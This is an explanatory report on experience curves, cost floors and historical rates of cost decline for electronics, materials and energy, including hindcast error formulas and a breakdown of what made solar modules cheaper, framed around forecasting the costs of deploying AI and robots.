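# Which costs of deploying AI and robots fall like electronics, and which are held up by materials

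## What is an experience curve, and what does it mean for a cost to be bounded by materials?

Deploying artificial intelligence (AI) means running finished AI systems for the people who use them. An AI data centre needs processors, memory chips, a building, cooling equipment and a constant supply of electricity. A robot needs sensors, motors, gears and a frame as well as a computer. The owner of either one also pays interest on the money used to buy it, and usually pays for insurance. Some of these things have become cheaper by a steady percentage for decades, while others cost about as much as they did a generation ago, or more. Some forecasts assume that the total cost of AI or robots will fall the way the cost of a product that became cheap fast did, such as the transistor, the solar panel or the electric car. To judge such a forecast, we need a way to describe how costs fall and what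 can stop them from falling.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of the cost of building airframes, in which the cost of each one declined as the total number built went up. The idea that an organisation might learn much as a person does is older: Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, traces it back at least another decade, to military procurement, and adds that Wright took care not to call his own result a learning curve. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products. They call it Wright's law, or the experience curve:

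cost = a × (cumulative output)^ω

Cumulative output means every unit anyone has made since the product began, which is a different quantity from this year's production. The constant a is the cost of the first unit. The exponent ω (omega) is negative for any product that gets cheaper with experience. Doubling the output multiplies the cost by 2^ω, so each doubling takes off the same percentage:

learning rate = 1 − 2^ω

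With ω = −0.32, 2^ω is about 0.80, so the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. (Some papers, including *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018), write the exponent as a positive number and put the minus sign in the formula. They also call the remaining 80% the "progress ratio", which is easy to confuse with the learning rate.) The same 20% reduction takes a thousand more units after the first thousand, but a billion more after the first billion.

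The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, built its own concept of the experience curve on evidence from semiconductors, an unusually fast-moving industry. According to BCG's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, it used semiconductors because the wide variety of devices let its consultants compare growth rates with rates of price decline.

The cause of the pattern is less settled than the pattern itself. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, list economies of scale, input prices and research spending among the other things that can lower a cost while cumulative output grows. Falling costs can also raise output, since a cheaper product sells more. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to lower a cost by ordering early. If experience lowers it, early orders make later units cheaper, but if scale does,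 the saving lasts only as long as the factories stay busy. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two explanations on 62 sets of historical data. Cumulative output gave better short-range forecasts than annual output did, which suggests some learning beyond scale, but the gap was small enough that scale probably matters too.

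A learning rate also depends on how much output is assumed to have come before the records begin. Suppose a product's output is 100 units in the first recorded year and grows 5% a year, while its unit cost falls 20% between the end of the first year and the end of the tenth. If earlier output is counted as zero, cumulative output rises from 100 to about 1,260 units, more than three and a half doublings, and the learning rate is 6%. Lafond and colleagues instead assume that production had always grown at the same pace, so they estimate earlier output as the first year's production divided by the growth rate, or 2,000 units here. Cumulative output then rises only from 2,100 to about 3,260 units, less than one doubling, and the same fall in cost gives a learning rate of 30%. The correction is largest for products that grow slowly, so learning rates for old, slow-growing industries should be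 treated with more caution than those for young ones.

### Decline per year

Forecasters usually want a date, and Wright's law does not contain one. The alternative is to let cost depend on time directly:

cost = c0 × e^(μt)

Here c0 is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ (mu) is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. A μ of −0.10 means a decline of about 10% a year (strictly 1 − e^μ, or 9.5%). Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat this formula as a generalised Moore's law. The original law was Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling about every two years. In the general version, the cost of any product can follow such a law with its own μ, which may be close to zero.

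When cumulative output grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and the time-based form describe the same history. Let cumulative output grow as e^(rt), where r is its growth rate. Put that into Wright's law and the cost changes as e^(ωrt), which is the time-based form with

μ = ω × r

This is Sahal's identity, after Devendra Sahal, who pointed it out in 1979. To work it once, take a learning rate of 20%, so that ω is −0.32, and suppose that cumulative output doubles every two years. Then r is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 2, or about 0.35, and μ is −0.32 × 0.35, or about −0.11. The cost falls by about 11% a year. Two such years leave 0.89 × 0.89, or roughly 80%, of the original cost, as one doubling should. Keeping the 20% learning rate and changing only the pace of output gives very different results on the calendar:

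| Cumulative output doubles every | r | μ | Annual decline in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | −0.22 | 20% |
| 2 years | 0.35 | −0.11 | 11% |
| 10 years | 0.07 | −0.02 | 2% |

A product with a low learning rate in a fast-growing market can get cheaper faster than one with a high learning rate in a mature market. If cost falls 10% with each doubling of cumulative production and a doubling takes one year, cost falls 10% a year, compared with about 3.5% a year for a product whose cost falls 30% per doubling but takes ten years to double.

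Nagy and colleagues measured ω, μ and r separately for each of their data sets and found that the identity holds closely. Lafond and colleagues suggest this is because production tends to grow roughly exponentially and adding it up smooths out fluctuations, so cumulative output grows at a nearly constant percentage rate. While that lasts, it is hard to tell from historical data whether experience or time is lowering the cost.

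Wright's law and the time-based form give different forecasts when growth changes. If an industry produces the same amount every year from its first year, its cumulative output takes one year to double, then two, then four, then eight. Under Wright's law, the annual cost decline then fades away, even though the learning rate is constant and no physical limit is holding the cost up. Lafond and colleagues consider the time-based form just as good for a business-as-usual forecast, and more convenient. Wright's law is the one to use for questions such as what happens to the cost if buyers order twice as many robots, provided that experience causes the decline.

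### Cost floors

Taken literally, Wright's law lets a cost shrink towards zero. Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning only buys you so much*, objected to this in forecasts for electric car batteries, some of which ended up with a finished battery cheaper than the materials inside it. Their remedy was to split the cost in two and let experience act on only one part. In its simplest form:

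cost = material content × material price + processing cost today × (cumulative output ÷ cumulative output today)^ω

The material term is a cost floor that the total cannot fall below without a change of design, material or process. For example, a product might cost $100 today, made up of $20 for two kilograms of metal and $80 for processing, with a learning rate of 20% on the processing alone. It would cost $46 after five doublings of output and $29 after ten. Applying Wright's law to the full $100 would give $33 and then $11, which is less than the price of the metal.

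After a single doubling, though, the two methods give $84 and $80. Ordinary noise in the data would hide that difference, so a long and steady decline is weak evidence that no floor exists. The way to detect a floor is to look at material's share of the total cost. That share also determines how much commodity prices affect the product's cost. If the price of the metal doubles, today's product costs 20% more, while the same product after ten doublings of cumulative production costs 70% more.

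The floor under a cost can change, and engineers spend much of their time working to lower it. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (Yao, Benson and Chueh, 2024) applies a version of the formula to each battery component separately. It lets mineral prices vary from year to year and lets the kilograms needed per unit of stored energy fall towards an engineering limit. It sets no floor for manufacturing because there was no sound way to set one, although factories will always need some machinery, labour and energy. A floor is credible when it is based on a stated quantity of material and a stated price. Floors set by judgement have a poor record. Yao and colleagues warn that those based on expert opinion have proved unrealistic, and *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that most energy-economy models overestimated the cost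 of moving to clean energy because they underestimated how fast renewables would improve.

What counts as a material depends on the firm, because one firm's raw material is another's finished product. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat battery costs in stages, with the cost of minerals as the floor for the battery chemicals and the cost of the chemicals as the floor for the battery pack. A pack maker's floor can drop because chemical plants have improved, even if the price of ore stays the same.

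### What it means to follow electronics or materials

A cost falls like electronics when the cost per unit of function, such as a calculation or a stored bit, drops quickly and keeps falling through many doublings of output. Costs that depend on kilograms of material, hours of site labour or commodity prices are bounded by materials, and making more of the product does little to lower them permanently.

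McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) draw a similar contrast in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, between commodities and "pure technologies", whose cost depends mainly on accumulated knowledge. They explain how commodity prices behave with an argument from finance. If traders could all see that a raw material was going to become much more expensive, they would buy and hoard it now, and the price would rise at once. If they could all see it becoming much cheaper, they would sell it short. This trading removes the predictable part of the price movement, so the price wanders with no dependable trend. The cost of a product that needs a fixed amount of such a material therefore has what they call a fluctuating floor. The argument requires something that traders can store or sell forward, so it does not apply to site labour, where cost depends on wages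 and on the hours a job takes.

McNerney and colleagues regard commodities and pure technologies as ends of a spectrum, and doubt that any real product sits at either end. A product can also move along the spectrum over time. The fuel cost of coal power behaved like the cost of a technology while engineers were still finding ways to get more electricity from each tonne of coal, and more like the price of a commodity once they had used up the easy improvements.

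Many costs fit neither label. Interest depends on lenders, and an insurance premium depends largely on expected claims. A machine's cost per hour depends on how many hours it works, which is unrelated to its production cost. New safety or pollution rules can raise a cost all at once by requiring the product to do something it did not do before.

### Cost, price, unit and shortage

Wright's law is about costs, but most published records show prices, which include the seller's margin. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and sells for $150, and some years later costs $80 to make but sells for $200 because demand exceeds supply. Plotting the price would suggest that the technology is getting worse. When competition squeezes a large margin, the price temporarily falls faster than the cost, which makes progress look faster than it is. Lafond and colleagues note that prices give a biased picture whenever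 prices and costs grow at different rates, which is typical where sellers set prices with future learning in mind. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for electric car batteries by using a model of how sellers set prices to estimate the underlying costs. The chipmaker's price is also the data centre's cost, so a data centre can face rising costs for processors that are getting cheaper to make.

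The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Suppose a new processor costs twice as much as the old one, draws twice the power and does four times the calculations. Its price has doubled per chip, stayed level per watt and halved per calculation. Price per calculation is the right measure for someone buying computing, and it underlies price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar of hardware buys after inflation. Price per watt is the right measure for someone sizing a power supply or a cooling plant. Robots are harder to compare, because they may differ in strength, reach and reliability, and a price per robot ignores those differences. Farmer and Lafond say that finding units that keep their meaning over time is a ubiquitous problem in this kind of forecasting. McNerney and colleagues give the Model T Ford as a warning, because its cost followed Wright's law quite well for two decades,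 until Ford replaced it with better cars that cost more.

A high price may also reflect a temporary shortage. In the formula above, a shortage raises the material price, or adds a margin on top of the whole, until new mines or factories open. A lasting limit is the cost that would remain if supply were plentiful, which is the least material that will do the job multiplied by what it costs to keep producing that material. A price chart alone seldom separates the two, so it helps to ask whether sellers are earning unusual profits, whether anyone can build more capacity, and how long that takes. After the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, battery mineral prices rose steeply enough to make batteries more expensive for a time, then collapsed. Manufacturers responded to expensive lithium by announcing factories for batteries that use sodium instead, and a switch of that kind changes the lasting limit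 because the battery then depends on different materials.

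## How fast have electronics, materials and energy actually become cheaper?

The broadest public record of falling costs is the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute from whatever cost histories they could find in articles, government reports and market research. Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from it and added a few series, for a total of 66 products. Of these, 43 are chemicals and metals, ten are forms of energy or energy equipment, four each are foods, consumer goods and computer hardware, and one is DNA sequencing. For each product, Farmer and Lafond calculated μ, the average yearly change in the logarithm of its cost, and tested whether the decline was large enough to distinguish from noise.

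Thirteen products failed the test: crude oil, gasoline, gas-fired power plants, onshore gas pipelines, nuclear electricity, Brazilian ethanol, maize, cane sugar, gas cookers, magnesium and three industrial chemicals. Six of the ten energy products failed, the worst result of any category, while all four hardware products passed. A product could fail even if its cost fell. Maize and primary aluminium (metal smelted from ore rather than scrap) both fell by about 2% a year, but only aluminium passed because the price of maize fluctuated twice as much.

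The table converts some of the rates into percentages and shows what a $100 cost would become after ten years at each rate.

| Group | Product | Years of data | μ | Change per year | $100 after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | $0.30 |
| Hardware | Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | $0.67 |
| Hardware | DRAM (computer working memory) | 37 | −0.45 | −36% | $1.10 |
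| Materials | Polyester fibre | 13 | −0.12 | −11% | $30 |
| Materials | Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | −2% | $82 |
| Energy | Solar (photovoltaic) modules | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | $37 |
| Energy | Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | +1% | $111 |
| Energy | Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | $367 |
| Consumer goods | Cars | 21 | −0.08 | −8% | $45 |

The costs of all four hardware products in the sample fell by 30% a year or more, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57% a year. None of the other 48 improving products had costs that fell by more than about 11% a year. Solar modules, the usual example of a fast-falling cost outside computing, are among these slower products. Their price fell from $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. That took 57 years, and would have taken under 16 at the transistor's rate.

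The car series in the table tracks performance instead of cost, as Lafond and colleagues point out, and measures experience by distance driven, so it is a poor guide to what a car costs to build. The size of the nuclear increase is uncertain because an average of yearly changes depends only on the first and last years, with the values in between cancelling out. A rise of 14% a year over that record would multiply the cost about twelvefold, yet Farmer and Lafond, using a series drawn from one of the same sources, say American nuclear power became two or three times as expensive. Both figures show costs rising, but the rate in the table is too uncertain to extrapolate.

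Raw material prices have changed the least. The price of coal stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond mention work with other collaborators on more than a hundred minerals, in which the price of each changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. Even a tenfold fall over a century would average only 2.3% a year.

### Similar learning rates, different speeds

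The gap between hardware and materials looks smaller when measured by how much cost falls with each doubling of output. Lafond and colleagues estimated the experience-curve exponent ω for 51 of the improving products. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric cookers, whose output did not grow. The learning rates and doubling times below follow from their estimates.

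| Product | ω | Learning rate | Cumulative output doubled every | Annual decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | −0.92 | 47% | 7.6 years | 8% |
| Transistors | −0.85 | 44% | 14 months | 39% |
| Titanium sponge (raw titanium metal) | −0.38 | 23% | 2.9 years | 9% |
| Solar modules | −0.38 | 23% | 2.2 years | 11% |
| Laser diodes | −0.27 | 17% | 10 months | 25% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.21 | 13% | 7.5 years | 2% |
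| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −0.07 | 5% | 1.9 years | 4% |

Laser diodes, the tiny semiconductor lasers used in disc players and optical cables, and primary aluminium had fairly similar learning rates. Laser diodes nevertheless became cheaper more than ten times as fast each year, because their output doubled every ten months while aluminium output doubled every seven and a half years. If laser diode output had grown as slowly as aluminium output, the annual decline would have been about 2.5%, according to Sahal's identity (μ = ω × r). It is physically impossible for a bulk metal to grow at the laser diode's pace, since its cumulative output would multiply by nearly 4,000 in a decade.

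Titanium sponge, a metal, and solar modules, a semiconductor product, had the same learning rate and became cheaper at nearly the same speed, so the learning rate alone does not separate electronics from materials. Transistors, DRAM and hard disks were exceptional because they had both high learning rates (38% to 47%) and output that doubled roughly every fourteen months or faster. Methanol appears to have had as high a learning rate as transistors, but that estimate depends heavily on a correction for output before the records began. The same correction gives American milk an implausible learning rate of 83%.

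The wind turbine row shows the reverse pattern. Output doubled every two years, but each doubling cut the cost by only 5%, so the cost fell slowly. For a new product, the growth of output is often harder to know than the learning rate.

### Testing the trends on the past

A trend that fits old data may still forecast badly, so Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at some past date and then checked against what happened. Moving through the data for 53 improving products one year at a time, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes in log cost, extended that average into the future, and compared the result with the recorded costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

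They assume that the log of a cost moves each year by its trend μ plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. A bad year is then not made up afterwards, and the forecast starts again from the new level. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ (tau) the number of years ahead, and m the number of past changes used to estimate the trend, then

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

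The first term comes from future shocks. Each of the τ shocks has variance K², so together they contribute K²τ, even if the forecaster knows the trend perfectly. The second term comes from error in the estimated trend. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. An error in the yearly trend grows in proportion to the number of years forecast, so it contributes K²τ²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, and beyond that most of the error comes from the trend estimate.

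Solar modules have a K of 0.15. Putting that into the formula gives the typical error (one standard deviation) as a factor by which the true cost may lie above or below the forecast:

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this simple version predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to clustered shocks, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones at all horizons. For solar modules, the correction raises the ten-year factor in the right-hand column from 1.7 to about 2.1. They forecast that from 2013 the cost of modules would keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost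 more in 2030 than in 2013.

Forecast errors also shrank as the historical data covered more years, up to 16, the longest window reported in detail. If trends changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Costs sometimes break from their trend, and the hindcast errors include those breaks, but the breaks were not common or large enough to make the method useless. There was some sign, based on much less data, that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

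In Nagy and colleagues' earlier comparison of six formulas, the typical forecast error works out to a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a little under 3 after twenty. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

#### Why Wright's law and the time trend tie

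Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than a plain time trend, even though it uses more information. Their test also used each industry's actual future output, which no real forecaster would know. When the time trend gave a large error, Wright's law usually gave one of similar size in the same direction.

Cumulative output grows too smoothly for the extra information to help much. The yearly growth of primary aluminium output varied with a standard deviation of 0.26, but the growth of its cumulative output varied by only 0.04. Lafond and colleagues worked out what this does to the expected error of Wright's law, leaving clustered shocks aside:

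expected squared error = σ² × (τ + (τ²/m) × r_f² ÷ (r_p² + s²))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks that Wright's law leaves unexplained, r_p and r_f are the past and future growth rates of cumulative output, and s is the standard deviation of its past growth. If output has grown steadily and continues at the same pace, the last fraction equals one and the formula matches the one for the time trend. Wright's law does better when past growth was erratic, because surges and stalls in output make it easier to see how cost responds to experience. According to Nagy and colleagues, the database has too few such histories to determine which law is right.

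If output grows twice as fast as it did in the historical data, r_f² quadruples, and so does the part of the squared error that comes from misjudging the exponent. Forecasts that rely on a sudden increase in production are therefore less certain than forecasts that assume business as usual, even if Wright's law is true.

#### Fast-improving products are harder to predict

Farmer and Lafond found that products with faster declines also had larger shocks. A straight line fits the relation well:

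K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (the yearly decline in log cost)

They knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investment in technology may trade risk against return, as financial investment does, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

Suppose we use the simple error formula to forecast ten years ahead from 33 yearly changes. A product with a μ of −0.50 should become about 150 times cheaper, with a one-standard-deviation range of 35 to 630 times. A product with a μ of −0.02 should become 18% cheaper, with a range of 7% to 28%. The second forecast has a much smaller percentage error, but the direction of change is far more certain for the first product, which becomes much cheaper even in a bad decade. Someone budgeting for aluminium can therefore be fairly confident of the price level but should expect the trend to lower it only slightly. For electronics, they can rely on a fall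 but not on a particular price.

### Weak points in the record

The data series are short, so a single year can change the result. Only six of the 53 improving products have more than 30 years of data, and several chemicals have eight or nine. Farmer and Lafond estimated from 13 years of data that laser diode costs fell 30% a year. Lafond and colleagues dropped one year because it lacked production figures, and got the 25% in the table above. Together, the two rates imply that the price fell by about two-thirds in the missing year.

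The sample is also old and lopsided. Of the 53 improving products, 39 are chemicals or metals. Most of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. They cover the post-war boom in plastics and synthetic fibres but not the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of feedstocks. Their typical declines of 5% to 10% a year are therefore not a reliable guide to the normal rate for materials today.

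Selection is a more serious problem. The database draws on published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to write about products that became cheaper. Farmer and Lafond then tested their method only on products that had improved over their full history, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have identified. They found that randomly removing half the products made little difference, but this does not test for selection bias, since every remaining product had still improved. The error formula therefore suits products with a record of falling costs better than ones that have barely entered production. A new product may have no decline to extrapolate, since 13 of the 66 products had not improved, and the true share may be higher.

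Some of the "costs" are prices or use poorly matched units. A television set from the end of its series, for example, is better than one from the start. Farmer and Lafond think cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate. Mixed units also make comparisons between products less reliable, including between hardware and everything else. But the gap between 11% and 30% a year is too wide for ordinary measurement error to explain.

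The last weakness is that the laser diode's tenfold advantage over aluminium could partly reflect buyers responding to a price that was falling for other reasons. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that separating learning from technical progress that would have happened anyway is a fundamental statistical problem. Nagy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested six formulas. The formula that let both time and experience lower the cost fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they removed it from the comparison.

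Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended on the needs of the war. Output did not simply rise steadily over time, which helps separate the effect of experience from that of time. About half of the fall in unit costs came from growing experience, and the other half from a trend that continued regardless. If the same split held for a product with a measured learning rate of 20%, an extra doubling of output would lower its cost by only about 10%. The split may differ outside wartime, but this is some of the best evidence on whether producing more lowers costs, because prices did not drive demand.

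### Tests since 2020

Newer tests have mostly covered energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts made from various past years for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from Wright's law or a time trend, and others from structured interviews with specialists. The statistical models came closer to the actual costs and were more likely to include them in their ranges. Nearly all the forecasts of both kinds were too pessimistic, whereas Farmer and Lafond found slight optimism at long horizons. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. One of the researchers cautioned, in the research institute CMCC's summary of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of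 technological change*, that the test covered a single period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. Because all six benefited from the same wave of support, they provide much less evidence than six independent cases would.

Expert forecasts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, as Farmer and Lafond note. In both cases, specialists underestimated how strongly the trend would continue, upwards for nuclear power and downwards for solar. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic.

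Experts seem to forecast costs better when they judge the product instead of its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked specialists how complex each component's design was and how much it needed customising for each site. They then matched the answers to learning rates observed in similar products. The projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs of concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges make overlap easier to achieve, so this shows that the method was not misleading in these three cases, but not that it was precise.

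The newer evidence for electronics is thinner. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend-based methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later data fell within the forecast's range. But four years is a short horizon for such a regular trend, and the number of transistors per chip can keep rising after the cost per transistor has stopped falling.

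Longer records can also show a cost trend changing. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) reports that over the past three decades solar electricity became about a hundred times cheaper and wind electricity about ten times, or roughly 14% and 7% a year. It forecasts that solar costs will probably keep falling, while wind may soon reach its cost floor. However, such changes are difficult to detect early. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) found that some models of energy technology were overfitted or relied on selectively chosen data, which made their conclusions unreliable. Baumgärtner's thesis applies this criticism to models that had forecast limits to the spread of solar and wind power, and finds that many of their results do not hold up.

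Nobody appears to have extended the broad cross-industry dataset. The most accessible version, Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), still used the Farmer and Lafond series in a copy archived in July 2026, and its data run from 1929 to 2013. The 66 products include no lithium-ion battery, AI processor, electric motor, gearbox or data centre. For most of what goes into an AI system or a robot, the dataset therefore provides only past products for comparison, and evidence on the parts themselves has to come from elsewhere.

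## Why do some costs keep falling while others stop?

To predict the cost of an AI processor or a robot joint from that of a past product, a forecaster needs to know why the past product became cheaper and whether the same cause applies to the new one. Engineers mostly lower unit costs by making the working parts smaller, building bigger plants, making the same unit many times, or redesigning a product so that its parts can improve separately. Each method greatly reduces the cost of some products and has almost no effect on others.

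### Smaller parts and bigger plants

Chipmakers print transistors on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The cost of processing a wafer depends mostly on its area and the number of steps, and much less on how many transistors the pattern contains. If engineers halve the length and width of a transistor, four times as many fit on the same wafer. Even if the finer process makes each wafer 50% more expensive, the cost per transistor falls by more than 60%. The raw material adds little to the cost. A standard 300-millimetre wafer contains about 130 grams of silicon, worth roughly $3 at the $26 a kilogram that solar manufacturers paid in 2012, while a finished wafer of advanced chips sells for thousands of dollars.

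Miniaturisation works because a smaller transistor can still represent a one or a zero. Shrinking a product that delivers force, power or stored energy reduces how much it can deliver. A solar cell with half the area collects half the light. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its material to an eighth, but if the magnetic force on each square centimetre of the rotor stays the same, its torque (turning force) also falls to an eighth, so torque per kilogram does not change. Shrinking can therefore make a robot's computer much cheaper without doing the same for its joints.

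Heavy equipment gets cheaper per unit of capacity by getting bigger. Doubling a storage tank's height and diameter multiplies its volume by eight but its wall area by only four, so each litre needs half as much steel if the walls stay equally thick. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb that equipment cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, so doubling the capacity raises the total cost by about 52% and lowers the cost per unit of capacity by about 24%. The saving in steel disappears for tanks under pressure, because a wider tank needs thicker walls and uses as much steel per litre as a small one at the same pressure.

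Scale also lowers costs in factories, where the effect is weaker but still large. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) assumes that the labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment cost of each solar module scales with plant size to the power −0.27, so doubling the size of a plant lowers these non-material costs by 17%. Between 2001 and 2012, the typical plant's output grew from about 81,000 modules a year to 3.35 million. By this formula, that growth alone would cut non-material costs per module by 63%. Cutting the remaining non-material costs by 46% would take another tenfold increase in plant size.

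### Repetition and separable designs

A company can add a gigawatt of generating capacity by building one large power station or by making about 2.5 million solar modules of 400 watts each. The power station gives its builders experience with only one unit, while the module maker goes through 21 doublings of cumulative output. If each doubling cuts the cost by 10%, the last module costs roughly a tenth as much as the first.

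*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) contrasts technologies across this range of sizes, from smart thermostats and e-bikes to light rail and carbon capture plants. In a later talk, Wilson (2023) called the small, cheap, repeatable ones "granular" and the large, indivisible ones "lumpy", and listed faster learning among the advantages of granular technologies. Lumpy technologies get cheaper mainly when they are built larger, as the tank does. Solar modules benefit from both effects, because manufacturers make many copies of a small product in a very large factory.

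Producers learn less from repetition when every unit is different. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates and argued that design complexity and the need for customisation explain much of the difference between technologies. A solar module is much the same in India as in Switzerland, but the right way to insulate an old building depends on the building, the climate and the owner's taste. According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), which summarises their comparison of 12 technologies, much of the knowledge behind a customised product can quickly become obsolete in a new setting. Engineers also learn slowly from large projects because few are built. An engineer who spots an improvement in a nuclear plant may have to wait years to try it in the next one,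 whereas a factory engineer can try an improvement on the next batch.

Customisation can decrease over time. Malhotra and Schmidt gave wind turbines as an example in an interview with the journalist David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* Early turbines came in many local designs, but manufacturers later moved to common platforms that they adapt with changes such as different blade coatings for cold or desert sites. Schmidt added that a product can be too simple to learn from. Making a stone axe takes perhaps five steps, which leaves little to improve, while making a solar module takes hundreds.

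To judge how complex a design is, Schmidt suggests asking whether changing one component forces changes in others. You can put a bigger battery of the same voltage in a phone with no other changes. A wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers also strengthen the rest of it. By this test, a phone is less complex than a wind turbine, even though it has many parts.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how a technology's design affects how fast its cost falls. The model starts with a single part whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Engineers try new versions at random and keep one only if it is cheaper. If the current cost is c, a random version is cheaper with probability c and then saves c/2 on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. As the part gets cheaper, improvements become rarer and smaller,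 and after t attempts the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t. If attempts grow in step with output, this is Wright's law with a learning rate of 50%.

Now suppose that changing one part also changes the cost of others, so that d parts have to change together. Engineers accept the change only if the combined cost of all d parts falls, which is much less likely. Over the long run the model gives

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

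where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The learning rate is 21% when γd is 3, about the typical value in historical data, and 11% when γd is 6. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate, which fits the example of the phone.

Real parts differ in how many others they affect. In the model, each part improves mainly through the smallest group of parts that includes it. The part whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly and limits how fast the whole product gets cheaper. As the other parts get cheaper, this part comes to make up most of the cost. The product's cost then changes little for long periods and drops suddenly whenever someone improves it. A design that spreads its cost over many equally improvable parts gets cheaper more steadily.

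The model is hard to test because nobody can measure γ independently of the learning rate it is supposed to explain. McNerney and colleagues point out that real designers draw on experience, whereas the model has them search at random. The model also assumes that a cheaper version of every part always exists, so it explains why costs fall at different speeds but not why they stop. Malhotra and Schmidt's evidence is more concrete, but it depends on how they classified each technology, and they call for more systematic and replicable methods of classification.

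### What made solar modules cheap

Kavlak and colleagues measured what actually lowered the cost of one product, the crystalline silicon solar module, from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012 (in 2015 dollars). They began with an equation that adds up silicon, other materials and plant costs, then divides by the power of the module and by the yield, the share of production that is not faulty. The variables changed at the same time and multiplied each other's effects, so changing them one at a time would not give shares that add up. Instead, they took a typical value for each cost item over the period,

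typical cost = (starting cost − final cost) ÷ ln(starting cost ÷ final cost)

and multiplied it by the logarithm of the factor by which each variable had changed its cost. For example, silicon fell from $10.88 a watt in 1980 to $0.56 in 2001, so its typical cost was $3.48. The three items together had a typical cost of about $12.30. Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that becomes electricity, rose from 8% to 13%, and ln(13/8) is 0.49. Efficiency therefore accounts for about $6 of the $25 fall in those years.

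| Change | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Thinner wafers and less wasted silicon | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
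| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

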